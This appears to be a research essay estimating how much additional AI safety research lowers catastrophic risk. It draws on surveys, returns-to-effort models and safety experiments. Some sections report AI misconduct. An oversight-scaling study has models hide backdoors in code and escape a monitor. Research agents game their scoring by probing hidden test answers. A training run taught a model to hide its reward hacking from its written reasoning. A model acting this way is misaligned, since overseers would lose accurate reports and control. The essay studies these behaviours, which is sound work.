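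In January 2026, Transformer reports, David Dalrymple, a program director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5–8 percent, down from 40–50 percent, even if alignment makes no further progress. By that estimate, all future progress on alignment could reduce the risk by at most 8 percentage points. Extinction is a narrower event than takeover, but that probably doesn't fully explain the large difference between Dalrymple's and Greenblatt's estimates. The two seem to disagree mainly about how dangerous AI would be without further progress on alignment.

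### Shah's estimates with and without extra work

Rohin Shah, who now leads work on AGI safety at Google DeepMind, estimated the effect of safety work in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. He said that if longtermists (people who give great weight to the far future) did nothing more, there was a roughly 10 percent chance that AI would cause extinction by working against humans. He later supposed that their work could halve this to 5 percent. Asked about surprisingly large efforts, he guessed 1 in 25 or 1 in 30 (4 or 3.3 percent). On these estimates, the expected effort lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, and a lot more effort lowers it by only another 1 to 1.7. He expected less from the additional effort because extra work by longtermists wouldn't bring a matching increase from everyone else, and because research has diminishing returns.

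Shah called these numbers very made up and soon revised them. To account for worlds where AI capability jumps suddenly, he added about 5 percentage points to the risk without longtermists' work and about 4 to the risk with it. Their work would therefore remove half of the original risk but only a fifth of the added risk. Assuming that it halves the total risk, as it would in worlds without such a jump, would overstate its value.

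The phrase "without extra work" is also ambiguous. A comment on *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* notes that the same estimate was reported with different conditions. One account referred to "safety research or something like that", another to any additional intervention, and a third to intervention by current longtermists. Under the third condition, companies and other researchers could still do much safety work, so the 10 percent isn't the risk at zero effort.

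More recently, in a December 2025 interview with Wiblin, Shah called catastrophic misalignment plausible but unlikely. He thought getting safety work implemented within a leading AI company was a bigger challenge than working out what to do. If he is right, more research will achieve little unless companies also put more effort into using it.

### A survey about too little research

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI surveyed about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports 44 replies, with a median answer of 20 percent. He also asked how likely the same loss was as a result of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended, and the median answer was 30 percent.

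The first question asks roughly how far safety effort could reduce the risk. Bensinger told respondents to compare the real world with one in which 10,000 top researchers spend 200 years on safety (2 million researcher-years) before AGI arrives. If the medians represented one person's beliefs, that effort would remove 20 of 30 percentage points, or two-thirds of the risk. Jones assumed a reduction of half.

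However, we can infer very little from such a large comparison about the effect of adding one more researcher. Suppose the field would otherwise put in 1,000 researcher-years. If returns are logarithmic, the 20-point reduction is spread over 11 doublings, and one extra researcher-year lowers the risk by 26 millionths. If returns are linear, it lowers the risk by only 0.1 millionths.

Respondents also made different assumptions about what else would change. One thought that a civilization willing to wait for all this research would be cautious enough to avoid most of the risk anyway. Another answered 15 percent on the assumption that the researchers would hand a blueprint to whoever built AGI, but would have said about 30 percent if the researchers built it themselves. A third gave 20 percent to the first question and 90 percent to the second, reasoning that technical research is necessary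 but far from sufficient. These respondents might agree about the value of research and differ only in these assumptions.

### How far to trust the answers

The people who answer such questions are not a random sample. Bensinger surveyed people at organizations that already worked on AI risk, and only about 38 percent replied. Many had chosen careers that make sense only if safety work helps.

Survey results like these can depend heavily on the sample and the wording. For a similar survey, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) contacted 135 safety and governance researchers and received 75 replies. The median estimate for the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI of any kind was 10 percent. Bensinger's median was 30 percent for catastrophes with one particular cause, which should be less likely, although his question also covered futures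 that are merely much worse than they could have been. A commenter on Bensinger's survey suspected that worried people were more likely to reply, or that something about the survey led people to give higher answers. The 20-point gap between the two surveys is as large as the effect Bensinger's respondents attributed to research.

Answers may also reflect a general attitude toward AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that the experts who worried least about AI were also the least familiar with basic safety concepts. A generally pessimistic respondent might give a high figure for every question about AI risk without considering how far research would change that risk, and averaging over more respondents wouldn't correct for this.

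### What a better survey would ask

A better survey would ask each person to estimate the risk at several levels of effort, such as half, double and ten times the present level. The next table shows the answers that each of the four curves compared earlier implies. All four curves give a 20 percent risk today and 10 percent with ten times the effort.

| Curve | Half | Present | Double | Five times | Ten times |
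|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 24.6% | 20% | 16.2% | 12.3% | 10% |
| Logarithmic | 23.0% | 20% | 17.0% | 13.0% | 10% |
| Exponential | 20.8% | 20% | 18.5% | 14.7% | 10% |
| Logistic | 20.0% | 20% | 20.0% | 19.9% | 10% |

People often round such answers to the nearest 5 percent. Without the question about five times the effort, the rounded answers would be the same for the exponential and logistic curves, and the same for the power law and the logarithmic curve. Even with that question, the last two would differ only because 12.3 rounds down to 10 and 13.0 rounds up to 15. A question about 100 times the effort would separate them more reliably, since the risk would be 5 percent on the power law and zero on the logarithmic curve.

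Respondents would also all need to consider the same catastrophe over the same period, use the same definition of effort (total work or annual spending), and assume the same date for advanced AI and the same degree of international cooperation. They could separately estimate how much risk would fall if developers fully used the methods they already have. Their answers would help distinguish people who think more research is useless from people who think companies will ignore it.

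Even careful answers would be opinions about an event nobody has observed. Respondents could also predict something researchers can check within a year or two, such as how much doubling the budget would reduce a particular kind of deception in new models. The accuracy of those predictions would give some indication of how much to trust their curves.

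## What do other fields show about returns to effort?

Experts' claims about risk curves are opinions about an event nobody has observed. Other fields have decades of records on effort and results, and these records at least show which shapes of curve occur in practice.

### The law of logarithmic returns

For a single problem of unknown difficulty, the forecast returns to effort are logarithmic. In a later essay, Cotton-Barratt argues that the observed returns in a field with many separate problems should be logarithmic too, and calls this the law of logarithmic returns. He assumes that difficulties range fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are no more valuable on average than easier ones, and that no single problem is worth far more than the others.

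Suppose a field has ten problems that each take between 1 and 10 units of work, ten that each take between 10 and 100, and so on up to 10,000, and it solves the easiest first. The first ten take about 39 units in total, the next ten about 390 and the ten after that about 3,900. Each tenfold increase in total effort therefore solves about ten more problems. If each unsolved problem independently carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, the risk starts at 33 percent and falls to 26, 18, 10 and then zero as the field solves each group of ten.

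Real researchers don't know exactly which problems are easiest. Cotton-Barratt also considers researchers who know everything and start with the problems that have the best ratio of benefit to difficulty, and researchers who know nothing and work on every problem at once. Returns are roughly logarithmic in both cases, though less exactly in the second. In one of his examples, a field works in parallel on 100 problems, each 5 percent harder than the one before. If returns were logarithmic, the value of another unit of effort would halve as total effort rose from 1,000 to 2,000 units. It falls only by a factor of 1.4, because the field concentrates on fewer problems over time. With 200 problems the factor is 1.9. He doubts that this departure from logarithmic returns matters much in practice, since most fields find new questions as they grow.

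A companion post, *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt 2015), compared the prediction of logarithmic returns with data on drug approvals, experience curves, quality of life and the history of research, and found that they supported it. But these data don't all measure the same kind of return. On an experience curve, each doubling of total production cuts a product's cost by the same percentage, which is a power law rather than a logarithmic curve. Both patterns give an equal step for each doubling, in either percentage or absolute terms, so a safety funder can't tell which one to use just because they appear in many fields.

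The law also doesn't apply if one problem, such as detecting deception, accounts for most of the danger. Cotton-Barratt suggests the single-problem model for such cases.

### When search beats the logarithm

Simple models of thinking often give logarithmic returns or worse. Suppose a researcher generates ideas at random, with quality following a bell curve, and keeps the best one. On average, the best of 10 ideas is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. Each tenfold increase in effort adds a little less than the one before.

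Searching through more ideas can help much more if a few are far better than the rest. If quality follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2, searching through 100 times as many ideas makes the best one about ten times as good. The researcher still has to recognize the best idea, which is easier for a proof than for an alignment method.

Breaking a problem into parts can help even more. A design with ten choices and ten options for each has ten billion possible versions, but if each choice can be judged separately, 100 tests are enough. Safety research could therefore have returns that are better than logarithmic where researchers can test components separately, but not where a fault appears only when the whole system is in use.

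### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best-known evidence on research productivity comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (the second author is the Charles Jones who modeled safety spending). They start from the identity

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

and find that across industries, products and firms, research effort has risen substantially while productivity in this sense has fallen sharply. Their best example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. As an essay in the magazine Asterisk explains, that pace looks like a refutation of diminishing returns until one counts the effort behind it. Keeping it up takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

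Whether this is discouraging depends on how output is measured. Between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, chip density doubled about 20 times while the number of researchers doubled only about four times, so density doubled about five times for each doubling of researchers. That fits a very steep power law. If risk fell the way density rose, doubling safety research would halve the risk five times, whereas Hazem guessed that it would cut the risk by 5 percent. The OECD considers this choice of measure central to the dispute over work by Bloom and colleagues, who treat productivity as constant only if the same number of researchers keeps producing the same percentage gain. Some critics think that is the wrong standard.

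Drug development fits the logarithmic curve better. In another analysis for the OECD, Scannell reports that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per inflation-adjusted billion dollars of research fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, halving roughly every nine years. When spending grows exponentially and new drugs are approved at a steady rate, the total number of drugs rises with the logarithm of total spending. The decline stopped around 2010, but each new drug now has fewer eligible patients, partly because companies have turned to rare diseases, so counting approvals overstates the recovery.

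Later studies disagree about whether ideas are getting harder to find. According to the blog Nintil, a 2020 study that applied the same method to firms in Germany and China found a similar decline. But Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed US firms' patents over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research rose, while firms' average growth, after allowing for their patents, fell.

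In *The Life Cycle of Ideas*, Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026) sorted 300,000 economics articles from 1950 to 2020 into 90 topics. A typical topic's share of new articles rose, peaked and declined, as if researchers had used up the easy ideas, but new topics kept replacing old ones and total output grew by 3.2 percent a year. The number of authors grew by 4.7 percent a year. Taken at face value, these rates imply that doubling the number of authors raised output by about 60 percent. Aghion and colleagues think this may understate the returns, because the same economists increasingly publish in journals outside the sample.

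If AI safety works like economics, diminishing returns within one line of research, such as training on human ratings, would be poor evidence about the whole field. But neither articles nor patents measure what a safety funder wants. Aghion and colleagues also describe a 2026 study of US manufacturers, which found that returns to research had risen since the late 1970s but knowledge went out of date faster as rivals competed. Safety projects could likewise be productive while the stock of useful methods grows slowly, because new AI systems make old methods obsolete.

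### How hard were the open problems in mathematics?

Mathematics shows more directly how difficulty is distributed, because it has well-known problems and clear dates for their solutions. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* estimates what fraction of conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia remained open after a given time. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the data closely, so mathematicians had about a 0.6 percent chance each year of settling a conjecture, however long it had been open.

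A constant yearly chance of success is consistent with models in which success gets less likely per unit of work, if effort was growing. In the Pareto version of unknown difficulty, the chance that the next unit of work succeeds after z units have failed is α ÷ z. If total effort grows at a constant rate g, the chance per year is also constant, at α × g. If effort on a typical conjecture grew by 3 percent a year, α would be about 0.2, and each doubling of effort would settle 13 percent of the problems still open. That is close to the 10 percent per doubling that Kwa took as a baseline.

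Bergal warns that the sample may be biased. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make the estimated half-life too short. Especially hard problems may also be more famous, which would make the estimate too long.

AI broke the pattern in 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025. At Bergal's rate, mathematicians would have resolved about 0.3 problems out of the 100 in six months.

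This doesn't refute logarithmic returns, because effort may have risen enormously, or many solutions may have needed only a little more effort than people had already made. The table shows what the Pareto model implies for different guesses about how much AI added to total effort.

| Total effort multiplied by | Implied α | Open problems solved by one doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 7 | 0.20 | 13% |
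| 100 | 0.08 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 4% |

If AI multiplied total effort by about seven, the burst fits the earlier record. If AI only doubled it, far more problems were close to a solution than one would have expected from that record. If AI multiplied it by a thousand, the problems' difficulties are spread more widely, and the remaining 68 may be very hard.

The right row is hard to identify because AI labor is hard to count. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing on its ChatGPT Pro service. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000, which would pay for less than a day of a researcher's time at $150 an hour.

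That price leaves out the failures. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each result cost about 11 times as much. For an earlier set of ten solutions, OpenAI reported a cost of under $2,000 each, but Willison (2026) pointed out in *1st August 2026* that the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without finding a solution. Individual results also differed widely from the average. One of the October results, a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, didn't come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it needed far more than three hours.

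Even knowing the full dollar cost of the AI work wouldn't settle the matter, because the increase in effort depends on how we measure it. In dollars, AI probably added little to the human work already done on many of these problems, which points to the top of the table. The increase may have been huge if we instead count the human labor needed to get the same results. But if we estimate that labor from the results, we can't then use those results to test the curve.

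The problems that are hard for AI may also differ from those that are hard for people. The October results covered 18 percent (90) of the 500 problems that AI models rank as most important, compared with 9 percent of all the problems OpenAI tried. This fits Cotton-Barratt's assumption that valuable problems aren't systematically harder.

The burst is a reason not to conclude that a problem such as alignment needs vastly more work just because attempts to solve it have long failed. It is weaker evidence that AI would solve alignment quickly, since a computer can check a proof more easily than it can check whether a model is aligned. As djbinder notes, a safety method, unlike a proof, may also stop working on the next model.

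### Airliners and software

Safety engineering is a closer comparison because its output is a reduction in risk. In *Airline safety* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that the chance of death per passenger boarding on commercial flights worldwide fell from 1 in 350,000 between 1968 and 1977 to 1 in 1.3 million between 1988 and 1997, and to 1 in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. This is a 39-fold reduction, with the risk halving about every nine years and no sign yet of a floor.

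This is an exponential curve over time, but its shape against effort depends on how fast effort grew. If the industry did the same amount of safety work every year, each unit of work removed the same share of the remaining risk. If total effort grew by 5 percent a year, the same record fits a power law in which each doubling of effort removes about two-thirds of the risk. At 10 percent a year, each doubling removes only about 43 percent. Better aircraft, radar and weather forecasts also served other purposes, so it is hard to say how much of their cost counts as safety effort.

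Software engineers have a better measure of effort, which is testing time. In 1964 James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, found that failure rates of several kinds of aircraft equipment fell as a power of total operating time while engineers fixed the faults that appeared:

failure rate = k × t^(−a)

Engineers later applied the same curve to software. With a at 0.5, halving the failure rate takes four times as much testing.

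Edward Adams's 1984 study of IBM software helps explain why. About a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use on one machine, while about 0.4 percent would each do so every year or two. Testing finds the frequent faults first. If engineers fix each fault the first time it causes a failure and add no new ones, Adams's distribution implies that going from 10 to 100 machine-years of testing cuts the failure rate by a factor of about three, close to the square root of ten that the power law predicts when a is 0.5.

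### Where the analogy breaks down

Airlines and software companies learned from a steady supply of failures that people could investigate afterwards. Without failures, it takes a long time to establish from experience that a system is safe. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed in 1993 that if people know nothing else about a system, running it for t hours without a failure gives only about an even chance that it will run for another t hours without one. Similarly, a year without an AI catastrophe would, by itself, justify only about 50% confidence that the next year will pass without one. Smaller AI failures can provide more information, but only if they have the same causes as the large ones.

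The curves also describe technology that changes slowly compared with the pace of testing. If a program with Adams's distribution of faults has had 100 machine-years of testing, and a new version replaces a fifth of its code with untested code as faulty as the original was before testing, the failure rate rises to about 2.4 times its previous level. AI developers replace far more than a fifth of a system when they train a new model, although some safety methods carry over.

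Even for the same program, the curve is different when an adversary is looking for faults. After those 100 machine-years, the failure rate in ordinary use is down by 88 percent, but 81 percent of the original faults remain. Ordinary users will rarely encounter them, but an attacker can search for them and needs only one. A misaligned AI looking for a way around its safeguards would be in the attacker's position, so its developers could see everyday failures fall steeply while having removed little of the danger.

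Defenders can make up some of this loss by adding layers. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2026) models attackers who vary their attempts and learn from them, and finds that small increases in the number or quality of defenses can offset exponential increases on the attacking side. For example, if each layer independently stops 90 percent of attempts, adding one layer offsets a tenfold increase in attempts. This fails if the layers share a flaw.

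## What have AI safety experiments measured about returns to effort?

No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can plot catastrophes against years of safety work, as airlines can with deaths. AI safety experiments instead measure smaller things, such as how often a model lies under pressure, and compare them with hours of research, money or model capability. None measures safety productivity in the form the formal models need, which is how much a given amount of research lowers the hazard rate. Gan's figure of 8.3 percent a month, for example, comes from risk judgements, not from an experiment.

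### Why past trends can't settle it

Safety effort and AI capability have risen together, so it is hard to tell what each has done. Suppose that over a few years models become four times as capable (C), total safety effort (E) doubles, and some fault becomes half as common. A formula like the one in Aschenbrenner's growth model,

fault rate = k × C^a ÷ E^b

fits these facts with very different values of a and b:

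| a | b | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Capability makes no difference, and doubling effort halves the fault |
| 0.5 | 2 | Capability makes the fault more common, and doubling effort cuts it by three quarters |
| −0.5 | 0 | More capable models have less of the fault anyway, and safety work achieves nothing |

More years of data won't separate the effects of effort and capability if capability keeps quadrupling every time effort doubles. Researchers need cases where one changes without the other.

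### How much effort has there been?

By a rough count, about 300 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. Non-technical work, such as governance, grew from about 100 people to 500. If the technical field had always doubled every three years, it would have accumulated about 1,300 researcher-years by 2022 and 2,600 by 2025.

That is one doubling of effort. Over the same three years, the length of the tasks AI could complete would have doubled about five times, at the older pace of once every seven months, for a roughly 35-fold increase. Even a perfect record of AI faults would therefore cover only one doubling of effort, over a period when capability also changed greatly.

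Spending is less well documented. Growiec and Prettner give a figure of about $50 million for 2020. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid researchers, 600 people would cost about $180 million a year, excluding computing costs.

Counts of dedicated staff also miss a lot of work. In one collection of papers, which a language model sorted by title and abstract, known safety organizations or funders had backed 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 and 150 of the 954 from 2026. The number of backed papers grew 30-fold while the total grew 106-fold. If papers are a fair measure of effort, counting only the backed ones would give 4.9 doublings instead of 6.7 and overstate the benefit of each doubling by 37 percent. The totals are also uncertain, because safety is not clearly separated from neighboring topics such as fairness.

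### How oversight fares as models get stronger

Some experiments avoid the problem by holding the safety method fixed and varying only capability. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had up to 14 language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop another AI from getting away with something. They gave each model an Elo rating, the system used in chess, for each role it played. The overseer's chance of winning is

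1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of the overseen AI − rating of the overseer) ÷ 400))

so a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. They then compared these game ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which model gives better answers.

In Mafia, villagers try to identify a secret killer among them. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a third judges. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and another looks for it. In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape its monitor. Engels and colleagues used the fitted ratings to estimate how often oversight would succeed against an AI rated 400 points above the overseer, using intermediate steps where those help.

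| Game | Who gains more from general ability | Oversight success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Overseen AI | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Overseer | 9.4% |

A judge in Debate would be right half the time by guessing, which makes the figure for that game less impressive. In Backdoor Code, stronger models were more likely to write flaws that worked, but they were no better at hiding them.

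All four percentages are extrapolations to a gap of 400 points, because the strongest model in the experiment was only 274 points above the weakest. The models were also following instructions to play a role, and an AI that was actually trying to escape might behave differently.

These results help show how quickly a method loses its value as AI improves, which partly determines how fast the required effort rises. They don't show how much further research on oversight would help. The study's closest measure of effort is the number of steps in nested oversight, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, and every step has to succeed.

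The next table applies the formula from Engels and colleagues to a gap of 1,000 points, assuming that each point of general ability adds one point to both game ratings. The overseer's advantage is its lead in the game over an AI of equal general ability.

| Steps | Success with a 1,000-point advantage | Success with a 200-point advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 90% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 94.8% | 3.4% |
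| 6 | 95.2% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 94.5% | 1.2% |

When the game strongly favors the overseer, going from one step to two helps a lot. Further steps help less, and each one beyond the sixth does slight harm because the added chance of failure outweighs the benefit of a smaller gap. The risk of failure never falls below about 5 percent, and no number of steps is enough when the overseer's advantage is small.

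In this model, research that increases the overseer's advantage is worth much more than extra rounds of checking. If doubling the research on an oversight method added 100 points, it would multiply the odds of success in a single game by 1.8, raising a 10 percent chance to 16 percent. Nobody has measured how many points a doubling adds.

### Score against hours

Trials of AI agents that do alignment research come closer to a measured risk curve, because the agents' target stays the same while their effort grows. In the weak-to-strong trial by Wen and colleagues, nine agents closed 97 percent of the performance gap in a total of 800 hours of work over five days, at about $22 per agent-hour including computing costs. They beat two researchers who had spent seven days tuning earlier methods.

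The agents' rapid gains were partly specific to one dataset and one pair of small models. Taken at face value, their score leaves 3 percent of the problem unsolved. But when Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production model, the score improved by half a point, which is within the noise. Of two ideas that worked on chat data, one also worked on both mathematics and coding, while the other failed on coding.

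The shape of such a curve also depends on whether effort is measured in hours or dollars. In the trial by Chen and colleagues, five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, or 240 agent-hours. Human researchers proposed about four ideas per fault and had up to eight hours for each idea, or roughly 35 hours. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap to perfect behavior and the humans 20 percent. The agents worked about seven times as many hours, but at $4 an hour rather than $150, they cost about a fifth as much, excluding GPUs. The agents therefore closed less of the gap per hour than the humans but far more per dollar.

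These trials can also show progress where there is none, because they plot the best score so far, which can never fall. Suppose every method an agent tries is equally good, and random error moves each measured score by about two points (one standard deviation). The best of 10 attempts would then look 3 points better than average, and the best of 150 would look more than 5 points better. The curve would show smooth progress with diminishing returns even though the methods had not improved.

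Some agents exploited the scoring. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted the same method, which could score higher by chance. Wen and colleagues found agents working out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The gains in Chen and colleagues' trial weren't just luck, though, since the models also did better in separate conversational audits, and those results improved as the benchmark scores rose.

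When scores level off at the end of a run, that isn't good evidence that the fault can't be reduced further. The scores may level off because the agents have run out of ideas. Agents tend to settle on one kind of solution. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. When Chen and colleagues accepted only novel methods, scores on two faults matched or beat those of ordinary runs, although audit results improved for power seeking and got worse for sycophancy.

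The results were different for harder questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents used hundreds of GPU-hours on research questions from two AI papers. They reviewed the literature well, ran real experiments and made minor findings that interested the papers' authors, but all that computing didn't produce a substantive answer to either question.

That is what we would see if effort were still below a threshold, but a bad search would look the same, and there is direct evidence that this search was bad. The agents committed to unpromising approaches too early, even though the researchers had told them to explore for 48 hours before writing anything up (another agent could waive the rule). As in Wu's model, effort spent on too few approaches is weak evidence about how hard a problem is.

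### Faults in successive models

Developers publish test results for each new model in system cards. These cover the models people use, but the record is short. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published that May, was the company's first to include a detailed alignment assessment. If safety effort has kept doubling every three years, cumulative effort has grown by only about 44 percent since then, while models have changed a great deal.

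The clearest improvement is the near-disappearance of blackmail from Anthropic's tests, which Leike describes. Because it followed specific changes to training, it is better evidence that effort works than a general trend would be. But once a test finds no failures, it can't measure further progress. Zero failures in 1,000 independent trials is still compatible with a true rate of 0.3 percent, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million uses. To show that the rate had halved again, developers would need thousands more trials or a harder test, whose results couldn't be compared directly with the earlier ones.

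Comparing developers can help to separate the effect of effort from that of capability. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether new models would try to persuade people on harmful subjects such as radicalization. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had improved to almost no compliance on extreme topics. Google's models had got worse, and Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. All three companies were leading developers, so progress in capability doesn't by itself determine how common this fault is. The difference probably reflects how much each company worked on the fault or cared about it. Estimating how much additional effort reduces the fault would require knowing what each company spent on it.

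### When effort moves the measure and not the problem

In 2026 Google found that a training run had reduced the signs of reward hacking in a model while the reward hacking itself got worse. Reward hacking means taking shortcuts that score well without doing the task properly. The run penalized the model for this, but by mistake the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning, so the model could avoid some of the penalty by not mentioning its shortcuts.

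Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that words related to hacking became 61 percent less common in the model's reasoning over the run. Features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26 percent more common, and the share of hacks that the model used without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

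If those solution features are a fair count of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end of training for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks rose from 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. A 20 percent risk would have fallen to 7.8 percent if it changed in proportion to the wording, but risen to 25.2 percent if it changed in proportion to the number of hacks.

This was a small run and not part of any production model. Unlike most of the evidence on faults in successive models, it had a comparison. In a similar run where the penalty didn't take the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

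The case shows what is missing between any measured fault and the risk curve:

elasticity of risk = elasticity of the measured fault × pass-through

Pass-through is the share of a measured improvement, on a logarithmic scale, that carries over to the outcome people care about. If doubling effort cuts a measured fault by 30 percent and the pass-through is one half, the risk falls by 16 percent. A cosmetic fix has a pass-through of zero. In Google's run, the pass-through from hacking-related words to hacking was about −0.25, meaning that hacking got worse as the measure improved. Nobody knows the pass-through to the risk of catastrophe, even roughly.

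### What each curve predicts

Researchers can still test the curves on faults they can measure. Suppose a model of fixed capability shows some fault in 20 percent of tests after one unit of effort. The table shows what different curves predict as effort doubles. All except the threshold curve are set to give the same result after the first doubling.

| Curve | 1 unit | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
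| Power law | 20% | 17% | 14.5% | 12.3% | 10.4% | 8.9% |
| Logarithmic | 20% | 17% | 14% | 11% | 8% | 5% |
| Exponential, no floor | 20% | 17% | 12.3% | 6.4% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Exponential, 5% floor | 20% | 17% | 12.7% | 8.1% | 5.5% | 5% |
| Threshold at 10 units | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

A study that doubled effort once could rule out a threshold within that range, but little else. Four units of effort would still hardly distinguish the power law from the logarithmic curve, while eight would separate both from the exponential curves. Clearly distinguishing the power law from the logarithmic curve takes 32 units, but by then the logarithmic curve has met the exponential curve with a floor, so researchers also need measurements in between.

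### An experiment that could tell them apart

AI agents make such an experiment affordable. Researchers could freeze one model, choose one fault, and give separate teams of agents budgets of 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 agent-hours. Ten teams at each budget would use 5,040 agent-hours in total, which would cost about $20,000 at $4 an hour, plus the cost of GPUs. Each team would submit one final method, and the researchers would score it on tests that no agent had seen. Setting the budgets in advance avoids the mistake of plotting the best score so far.

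The repeats would also show whether progress is gradual or abrupt, which an average can't show. An average fault rate of 11 percent at some budget could mean that all ten teams ended near 11 percent, or that about half found a complete fix and the rest found nothing.

Repeating the experiment on stronger models would separate the effect of effort from the effect of capability. If it took twice the effort to reach the same fault rate on a model four times as capable, the required effort would grow with the square root of capability (an η of 0.5). If the whole curve changed shape, a slope measured on today's models would poorly predict the slope for later ones.

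Faults with a clear score may be the easy ones, so the design also needs some problems without a clear score. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the notes and code from completed research projects and comparing how they continue with what the human researchers did. They also suggest using problems solved after a model's training data ends. Older, weaker models have earlier cutoffs, which gives researchers more such problems. Varying the agents' budgets on these problems would show whether returns to effort on hard-to-score research resemble those on benchmarks.

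Researchers could estimate a pass-through, meaning how far fixing the faults people can see also fixes the ones they can't. Before the experiment, they would train a second, related fault into the model without telling the agents. If the agents cut the visible fault from 20 to 5 percent while the hidden one fell only from 20 to 14 percent, the pass-through would be about a quarter. However, the hidden fault would still be one that people had designed, in a model too weak to take over.
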